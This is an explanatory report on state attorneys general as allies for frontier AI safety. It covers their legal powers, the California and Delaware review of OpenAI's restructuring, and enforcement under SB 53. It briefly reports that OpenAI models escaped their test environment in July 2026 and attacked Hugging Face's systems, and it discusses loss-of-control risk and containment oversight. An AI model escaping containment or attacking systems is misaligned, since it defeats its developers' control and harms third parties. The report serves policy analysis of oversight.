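# Whether state attorneys general can be allies for frontier AI safety

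## What state attorneys general can do, and what frontier AI safety would ask of them

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who advises the state government on the law, represents it in court, and sues companies on the public's behalf. Most of what attorneys general have done about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns children who use chatbots and consumers deceived by a product. Frontier AI is a narrower subject, covering the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. People who work on frontier AI safety worry about catastrophes in which a developer cannot stop its system, or a system helps someone kill on a large scale. Attorneys general already have legal powers over these companies, so they could be allies. Whether they are depends on how far those powers reach and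 which cases attorneys general choose to bring.

### The office

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, the officials' nonpartisan forum. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature does so in Maine, and the supreme court does so in Tennessee. *Status in State Government* (Myers, 2018), a chapter of the association's handbook, describes the attorney general as both legal adviser to the state's branches and agencies and the principal legal representative of the public interest. These roles can conflict, since a governor may want one legal outcome while consumers need another. MultiState, a government-relations firm, considers this dual role the most important thing to understand about the office.

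Attorneys general have a good deal of independence when they come into conflict with the governor. MultiState finds that the governor can remove the attorney general at will only in Alaska and Wyoming. Some attorneys general have taken their own governor to court. Myers recounts a 2016 Kentucky case in which the attorney general sued the governor for cutting money that the legislature had set aside for a state university. The state's supreme court held that the attorney general could bring any action thought necessary to protect the public interest. Courts in Alabama and Louisiana, however, have ranked the governor above the attorney general. Still, in most states, a governor who wants to keep AI companies happy will find it hard to make the attorney general drop a case against one.

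Many elected attorneys general hope to run for higher office. Three sitting attorneys general won governorships in the 2024 elections alone, MultiState notes. This ambition gives them a reason to bring cases that the public notices, which helps a cause while it is in the news but may leave it neglected afterwards. Elections can also suddenly change an office's direction. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) reports that Democrats won five Republican-held offices in November 2026, including those in Texas and Ohio, and that attorneys general typically have sweeping discretion over which cases to bring or drop. The new attorneys general will also face pressure to listen to local business, including large multinational corporations.

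A typical regulator, such as an aviation authority, writes rules in advance, issues licenses and inspects. An attorney general mostly applies general laws to conduct that has already begun, one company at a time, and does not approve AI models before developers train or release them. In *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) sees this reliance on general laws as an advantage, because consumer statutes apply to any technology, are already in force, and spare developers a tangle of AI-specific rules. He also concedes that many offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI. When Stempson (2018) surveyed consumer protection divisions in *Consumer Protection*, another chapter of the handbook, their staffs ranged from two people to 45.

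Frazier's case is strong for ordinary consumer goods, because the first injured buyers alert the attorney general's office and later buyers benefit. The method is much less suited to a technology whose first serious accident could also be its worst.

### How an action runs

An action usually starts with a consumer complaint, a news report or a tip from a company employee. Many offices first try voluntary mediation, in which a neutral official goes between the customer and the business. The attorney general may seek money for consumers but does not act as their lawyer, as the National Association of Attorneys General explains in its introduction to consumer protection. The client is the public, so an office can pursue a pattern of conduct across many complaints and can decline a case that matters greatly to one family.

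Attorney general offices have too few staff to pursue every case. Stempson lists factors that may decide which ones go ahead: how many consumers the conduct affects and how badly, whether those consumers belong to a vulnerable group, how the case would affect state law, whether its publicity would educate people, and whether the victims have other remedies. The attorney general's own priorities also matter.

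The attorney general's office can next issue a subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, to make a company hand over documents or give testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), a law school text, points out that most civil litigants have no such tool. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, the office has usually been investigating for a long time before the demand arrives, and the investigation is not public. Kelley Drye's *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, a law firm's note to businesses, warns that even partial failure to comply can have serious consequences.

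The power has limits. In 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a New Jersey subpoena for a nonprofit's donor information injured the group's freedom of association, even though nobody had yet enforced it (Kelley Drye, 2026). The ruling could matter to charities and advocacy groups that work on AI, but it has little obvious bearing on a laboratory's test records, which an investigator of frontier AI would want most.

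Once the office has its evidence, the two sides often negotiate, and the case may settle. Stempson describes two forms of settlement. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company agrees to change its conduct and the state files no complaint, though many states require the parties to file the agreement itself in court. A later breach typically counts as sufficient initial evidence that the company violated consumer law. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, often together with the settlement, and a breach can put the company in contempt of court. Venable's *State Attorney General Investigations* (2025), another law firm's guide, says such agreements usually include payments, changes to the company's operations, and periodic reports to the attorney general. For safety purposes, the reports may matter more than the payments because they let the office keep monitoring the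 company after news coverage of the case ends.

If talks fail, the attorney general can sue and ask a judge for civil penalties, restitution to consumers, or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. States often work together in multistate actions, where a handful of lead states spend most of the time and money.

The steps can overlap, as they have in Florida. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a probe of OpenAI, widened it to possible crimes, and sued the company on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In late September he asked the judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models until additional safety measures were in place (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such a request binds the company only if a judge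 grants it.

### Four powers

Consumer protection law is the usual tool. Every state authorizes its attorney general to sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include safety promises. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled with Pieces, a company whose AI tool summarized patient information for at least four major hospitals. According to Frazier, Paxton alleged that the tool was far less accurate than Pieces had advertised. The settlement required Pieces to update its accuracy estimates and make sure that hospital staff knew the tool's limitations. The allegation was based on the company's accuracy claims rather than on an injury to a patient.

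The same reasoning could apply to a frontier developer. Suppose a company tells the public that it tests dangerous models only in a sealed, constantly monitored environment, but its internal logs show long gaps in the monitoring. An attorney general could argue that the company deceived its customers, even if no model escaped. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and an investigator can check a developer's conduct against each specific commitment in its framework. But a deception claim enforces a company's promises without addressing the underlying risk. A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, unless a statute such as California's SB 53 requires it to publish a framework.

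A public nuisance claim alleges that someone is interfering with a right shared by the whole community, and it does not depend on a promise or a purchase. The remedy is abatement, a court order to stop the interference. According to MultiState, attorneys general in many states also have inherited common-law authority to protect the public interest where no statute specifically provides for it. This combination suits cases in which the people at risk are bystanders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, uses it to challenge OpenAI's testing of its models. How courts will apply such a broad claim to AI development is an open question.

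Supervision of charities lets attorneys general address who controls a company and for what purpose, which their other powers mostly do not cover. Attorneys general are the main regulators of nonprofits in their states. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's guide to charities regulation, they check whether a nonprofit spends its assets on its charitable purpose and whether its directors fulfill their duties. Most can seek relief against directors who do not, or dissolve the organization. They can also reach settlements that require internal changes, periodic reporting or compliance monitoring. They often review the sale of a charity's assets to a for-profit business, typically when the charity is a hospital. This body of law applies to OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, but not to a developer that has never held charitable assets.

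The power to investigate crimes varies the most from state to state. Only Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island give the attorney general exclusive criminal authority, according to Open Casebook's *Criminal Authority and State Attorneys General* (2026). In other states, the office shares that authority with local district attorneys, who handle the vast majority of cases. Some attorneys general can investigate a violation of any state statute, while others can investigate only certain types of crime or need a request from the governor or another official, as the National Association of Attorneys General notes in its overview of criminal law.

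Florida has used this power against OpenAI. State prosecutors reviewed the chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and in April 2026 the Florida Attorney General announced a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT aided or abetted the crime (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others and its policies on reporting crimes, and that the company denied any responsibility. An inquiry like this starts after a crime has been committed, so its value for preventing a different and larger harm lies mainly in the documents it brings out.

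### Catastrophic risk and the missing complainant

The fear most particular to frontier AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer fails to prevent or stop it. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Safety advocates also want to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a person using a capable model to carry out a biological attack. As a rough measure of scale, SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Advocates also care about sound company governance because, if commercial pressure favors speed, somebody inside the company must have the authority and the motive to slow down.

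Attorneys general are more used to visible harm, meaning harm that has already happened to identifiable people. A 2013 settlement with Toyota is typical. Cars had accelerated suddenly and uncontrollably, and 30 attorneys general asserted that the company had failed to inform regulators or warn consumers. The settlement required Toyota to pay the states $29 million and prohibited it from misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles, as Stempson recounts. The prohibition covered future conduct, but the investigation began with incidents that drivers could report.

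A catastrophic risk gives an office much less to start from. The evidence is in test results, security logs and internal messages that customers never see. A customer of a developer with poor containment still gets a chatbot that works, and has no reason to complain. Bystanders have lost nothing yet and may never have heard of the company. If disaster comes, many people will complain, but restitution and civil penalties cannot undo mass death, and the damage may exceed anything the company could pay. Until then, the most likely complainants are employees, outside researchers and safety groups. On Stempson's list of priorities, their complaint would score poorly for the number of consumers affected so far, but it might score well for possible impact if the staff who read it believe it.

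An attorney general can act on a risk alone. Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, reached a settlement with Glow, the maker of a reproductive-health app, over safeguards that might have exposed users' information. *Data Defenders* (Frazier 2025) points out that no breach had occurred. But a leak of health data is a familiar kind of accident, and investigators can compare an app's security with common practice. There is much less agreement on what would count as adequate safeguards for a frontier model, and few offices have the expertise to judge them. Frazier urges civil society groups to supply that expertise through training and briefings, and safety groups are well placed to do so.

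### Four tests of an ally

An attorney general can be very tough on AI companies and still do little about catastrophic risk. Four questions help to tell the difference.

1. Does the office act on catastrophic risk? A lawsuit over a chatbot's advice to a teenager may be fully justified and yet leave loss of control, catastrophic misuse and company governance untouched. The thing to look at is the conduct that a subpoena, complaint or settlement addresses, whatever the press release emphasizes.

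2. Does it obtain information that outsiders lack? Internal test results and incident records would count, and copies of a company's blog posts would not. Because investigations are generally not public, an office may learn a good deal and publish none of it, so the answer will sometimes be uncertain.

3. Does it change company conduct before harm occurs? A binding commitment, a delayed release or better monitoring would pass. A letter that the company is free to ignore would not, and a fine for past conduct passes only to the extent that it alters what the company does next.

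4. Does it persist when no victim is visible? Signs of this would be an inquiry that began without an accident, or an office that still reads a company's safety reports a year after the headlines. This is probably the hardest test to pass, because elections and complaint systems both draw an attorney general toward people who have already come to harm.

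## OpenAI's restructuring: California and Delaware bargain over how a lab is governed

The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent more than a year examining OpenAI's restructuring plan before allowing it in October 2025. They relied on their authority to supervise charities, and no accident or injury to a customer had prompted the review. It dealt with who controls the company and whose interests its directors must serve when safety and profit conflict.

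### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation headquartered in California. Its stated purpose is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the press release that closed the state's review, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes from a state law on charitable trusts. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that ended California's review, states that this law covers nonprofits from other states that do business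 or hold assets in California.

OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, but donations did not cover the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to take in investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept full management control of the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A cap limited investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also promised in its Charter, a public statement of principles, that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

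Under this structure, the nonprofit's board managed the business. The two attorneys general could hold the board to its charitable purpose, so they could in principle challenge almost any major decision at the company, including a decision to release a model too early.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after that, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a journalist's analysis. OpenAI responded in December 2024 with a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The new company would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would receive shares in it and pursue charitable work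 in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI was under financial pressure to finish restructuring. In a court filing quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the company said investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them withdraw some commitments or reclaim money with interest if it failed to simplify its structure. Those terms made delay expensive, which gave the attorneys general leverage before they had filed anything.

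Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan came out, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California Attorney General Rob Bonta ran his own investigation and kept out of the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. Musk had named Bonta in the suit, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

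### What advocates asked for

Two groups of advocates wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025 with somewhat different demands. The first, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, sent Bonta its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) on April 9. The petition argued that a charity operating in California holds all its assets in trust for its charitable purpose, and that the attorney general must ensure the charity uses them for that purpose. The petitioners said OpenAI's board had already failed in this duty, because it had tried to remove Altman but could not enforce its decision, and because it had dropped a founding commitment to open-source research. They argued that giving up control of the business would be an even more serious violation.

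The petitioners pointed to the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers around the country converted into for-profit companies. California's regulators made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. The petitioners asked Bonta to halt OpenAI's restructuring, account for the full value of its assets, and move them to a nonprofit with a truly independent board.

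The health care precedent protects a charity's money, but people who worry about catastrophic risk care more about who can stop a dangerous project. The second group made control its central demand in an open letter to both attorneys general, dated April 17. The signatories included several former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, staff of the advocacy group Encode, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 experts in all. A few days earlier, twelve former employees had asked the federal court in Musk's case to accept their brief.

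The letter's legal argument starts from *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that clearly threatens the purpose is beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. OpenAI's purpose concerns how AGI turns out for humanity. The signatories therefore argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control, because money could no longer buy comparable influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

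They also pointed out that the attorneys general would lose power over the business once a public benefit corporation ran it, because only its shareholders, who would mostly want more profit, could sue over how the directors balanced profit and public benefit. The signatories asked the two officials to put 13 questions to OpenAI, stop the planned restructuring, and make sure that the nonprofit's board had the independence, staff and information to resist management.

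OpenAI's main defense was that it needed to restructure to compete. Its rivals could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, and OpenAI said its unusual structure made it harder to raise money and recruit. The signatories replied that making OpenAI more competitive helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first, and that the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the best reason to think so. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because a nonprofit with full control of a laboratory that has fallen far behind has little influence over how AGI is developed. OpenAI had already taken on investors in 2019 to avoid this.

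### The withdrawal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would continue to oversee it. The Delaware Department of Justice says the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and its announcement does not mention the advocates. The public campaign and the private talks ran at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

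A week later Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to both officials again to explain why nonprofit control alone was not enough. By default, Delaware law would require a director whom the nonprofit elected to the new company's board to balance profit against the public benefit, just like a director elected by investors. If the nonprofit fired the director for choosing profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The coalition added that it knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission. It therefore asked for a clause putting the mission above every other interest in the new company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that binds its directors.

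OpenAI contested the April petition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling Bonta that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus. Some critics wanted the officials to refuse any version of the deal. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, urged them to reject the revised plan as well, under which the nonprofit would hold a $100 billion stake. Public Citizen believed the combined OpenAI enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

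### Child safety enters the review

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a California high school student who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his relatives and helped him plan his death. On September 5, after a meeting with OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware, Bonta and Jennings sent a joint letter to the company's board. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that the letter cited Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

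The two attorneys general made the deaths part of their charity review rather than a separate consumer protection matter. They told the board that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They also reminded the board that the restructuring plan was "subject to review," as Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* notes. Their letter complained more broadly that OpenAI and its industry "are not where they need to be" on safety in developing and deploying AI products, as quoted by the radio station WJBC.

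In response, Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month, and OpenAI announced parental controls and work on software to predict a user's age. Bonta said he felt Altman was "authentically committed" to addressing the problems. He also noted that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety because his office was still reviewing the restructuring, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms in Wake* (2025).

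The Raine lawsuit may have prompted some of these changes by itself. Still, two attorneys general with no AI statute to enforce secured a meeting with the chief executive within weeks, which shows how useful a pending approval can be.

The deaths brought the review most of its public attention in its final months but had little visible effect on the written deal. The memorandum's only sentence on the subject says that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others." The terms on who can stop a dangerous model are far more detailed.

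### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents contain largely the same 20 concessions. These are the main ones on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The certificate of incorporation contains this rule.
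- The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, stays with the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
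- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board meetings and receives any safety information that the company's directors receive. Zico Kolter, who already chaired the committee, kept the position.

The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

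The attorneys general also obtained rights for themselves. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations for these meetings. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special voting shares, or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also notify him before any material change to the safety committee's authority. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

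These rights leave a large gap because they cover changes to the company's structure but do not oblige OpenAI to report safety incidents. If a model escaped from its test environment, the memorandum would not require OpenAI to notify Bonta, although his staff could ask about it at the next meeting. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach. It defines the committee's authority partly by reference to an unpublished board resolution of September 2024, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

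Bonta had other aims besides safety. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he listed three achievements: protecting the charitable assets, making safety a priority, and keeping OpenAI in California. The memorandum's preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length, and its first numbered commitment concerns the headquarters. A state official has good reason to want these things, but wanting them gives some bargaining power to a company that could move elsewhere.

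### What the two states gave up and gained

The Not For Private Gain coalition called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Both judgments are reasonable, because the first compares the result with the original proposal and the second compares it with the mission. The table follows the coalition's comparison.

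| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, at management level | No | It appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit's control | No | Only through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
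| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop and assist survive? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but it is not in the certificate of incorporation |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold |

The critics' best argument is that the duty to put the mission first, which covered the whole business before the deal, now covers only safety and security. Directors can therefore weigh profit when they decide, for example, what the company lobbies for. The people who enforce the narrower duty are also poorly placed to do so. When the deal closed, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit was overseeing a company that its own directors ran. Other shareholders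 can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, which might discourage a director from being too cautious. The nonprofit's right to extra shares also depends on very fast growth, which gives it a financial reason to favor speed.

The officials also gave up much of their bargaining power. During the review, OpenAI needed them to agree not to object, and it had investors waiting. Now that they have agreed, they would generally have to show that OpenAI had broken a duty to force further changes. Bonta kept some protection because his agreement depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, could give the officials another chance to bargain if it requires a change that triggers the 21-day notice.

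However, the deal created safety duties that no statute then imposed. California had enacted SB 53 a month earlier, but the law did not take effect until January 2026, and it relies on a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. The memorandum goes further, for OpenAI alone, by giving a particular committee the power to stop a release and forbidding that committee to consider profit. Not For Private Gain also saw a chance of more active oversight than before. The attorneys general could always supervise OpenAI, but now they had specific terms to check and regular meetings at which to check them.

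Refusing outright would have been risky for the two states. A lawsuit would have tested charity law on a company quite unlike a hospital, and losing might have left them with neither an agreement nor a credible threat. So the deal was probably worth making for safety, provided that somebody used the powers in it. But it bound only OpenAI, not the other frontier developers.

The advocates seem to have influenced the terms. In May they had asked that the certificate of incorporation include a duty to put the mission first, and the final deal included such a duty for safety and security decisions. It also required the company to adopt the Charter, which the April letter had asked OpenAI to keep. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions." The officials may have reached the same ideas independently, but the overlap is better evidence of influence than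 the timing of OpenAI's retreat in May.

### The first year under the agreement

In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or what worried the committee. The testimony is still evidence that a body the attorneys general protected has slowed releases before any harm occurred. But the committee already had this authority before the deal, so the deal may have kept such delays possible rather than caused them.

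There is less evidence that the nonprofit can supervise the company day to day. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign in September that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." OpenAI's main safety framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

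On September 9, 2026, OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent director by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, only to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, called this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. The same critics had told Bonta in a letter that May that the structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. The appointment still matters, because advocates had asked for this kind of director, one who understands loss of control and owes nothing to shareholders.

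In the same September audit, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 terms. It rated five as compliant and three as potentially noncompliant, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. It rated another eight as "presumed compliant," which mostly meant that nothing public suggested a breach. This group includes the meetings with the attorneys general, because neither their frequency nor their content is public. The audit records no enforcement action by either office. Bonta and Jennings may have pressed OpenAI hard in private, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has also sought the two offices' help, asking them in April 2026 to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

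The agreement faced a much harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of their isolated testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the attack happened before any release. Its authority over development practices probably extends to testing, but it could act only if somebody told it about the problem. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack, but not whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures.

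Bonta's office investigated and then, in November, sued both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, a broad California statute on business practices, and on public nuisance law. The state could also use both against a developer that had never been a charity. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the office did not get what it needed despite the memorandum's promise of timely information.

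Jennings also responded to the hack. Her office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). This is the clearest public sign that Delaware has gone beyond the scheduled meetings. The subpoena came a year after she approved the restructuring, and only after there was an identifiable victim. Both offices could have asked OpenAI about its testing at any quarterly meeting before July, and neither has said whether it did.

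## What the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let attorneys general enforce

Charity law reached only OpenAI, but three states have passed laws that apply to large frontier developers. California's governor signed its law in September 2025, New York's in December 2025 and Illinois's in July 2026. All three laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to a state agency. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to do so. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026.

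### Which developers SB 53 covers

Safety advocates helped create this role for the attorney general. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it in July 2025 to follow the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify."

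The law covers frontier developers and sets a further category for large ones. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

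Revenue matters because SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for violating these duties. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would therefore face no fine under SB 53. The attorney general might still be able to sue it under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves other remedies intact.

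The computing threshold may also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it reports to the legislature and cannot change them itself.

### A plan the developer writes for itself

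A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models used only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

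A company's duty to comply with its own framework gives the attorney general the most to enforce. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then releases a model without that testing. The attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that the model hurt anyone or that a customer relied on the promise. The first alleged breach of SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, concerns this duty.

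SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each required subject, but it sets no minimum level of safety. A company could write that it will consider outside testing where appropriate, and an attorney general would find it very hard to prove a breach of that sentence. Despite the duty to publish, a company can therefore limit its legal risk by promising little, although public criticism and the duty to justify changes may discourage this.

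SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to formal documents. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Unlike under ordinary consumer law, the attorney general does not have to connect the statement to something the company sold, which makes the ban more useful in this respect.

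Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties could add up if a court counted every misleading statement separately, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. It also doesn't provide for a court order requiring a developer to follow its framework or withhold a model. An attorney general who wants such an order must rely on other laws, as Bonta did when he sued OpenAI in November.

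Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, though certain employees can sue separately over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Leaving enforcement to a single office protects developers from many private lawsuits and makes consistent enforcement more likely. But a safety group with good evidence of a breach has to persuade the attorney general to sue, and the company pays no penalty if the attorney general lacks the staff or the interest.

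### Who sees the information

Most of the confidential information that developers report under SB 53 goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. The office may let only staff with a specific need to know see material on internal use.

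No clause requires anyone to send incident reports to the attorney general. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to "appropriate state agencies," which presumably include the attorney general's office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement agency. That agency might be the attorney general's office or a local police department.

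This arrangement makes the reporting duty awkward to enforce. To sue a developer for failing to report, the attorney general must learn about an incident the company did not disclose, then find out from the Office of Emergency Services whether it received a report. A subpoena can produce the evidence, but the attorney general's staff need a reason to send one. They could reduce the problem by arranging for the office to share every report with them, which the law appears to allow.

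SB 53 protects covered employees who report directly to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors every quarter on what comes through it.

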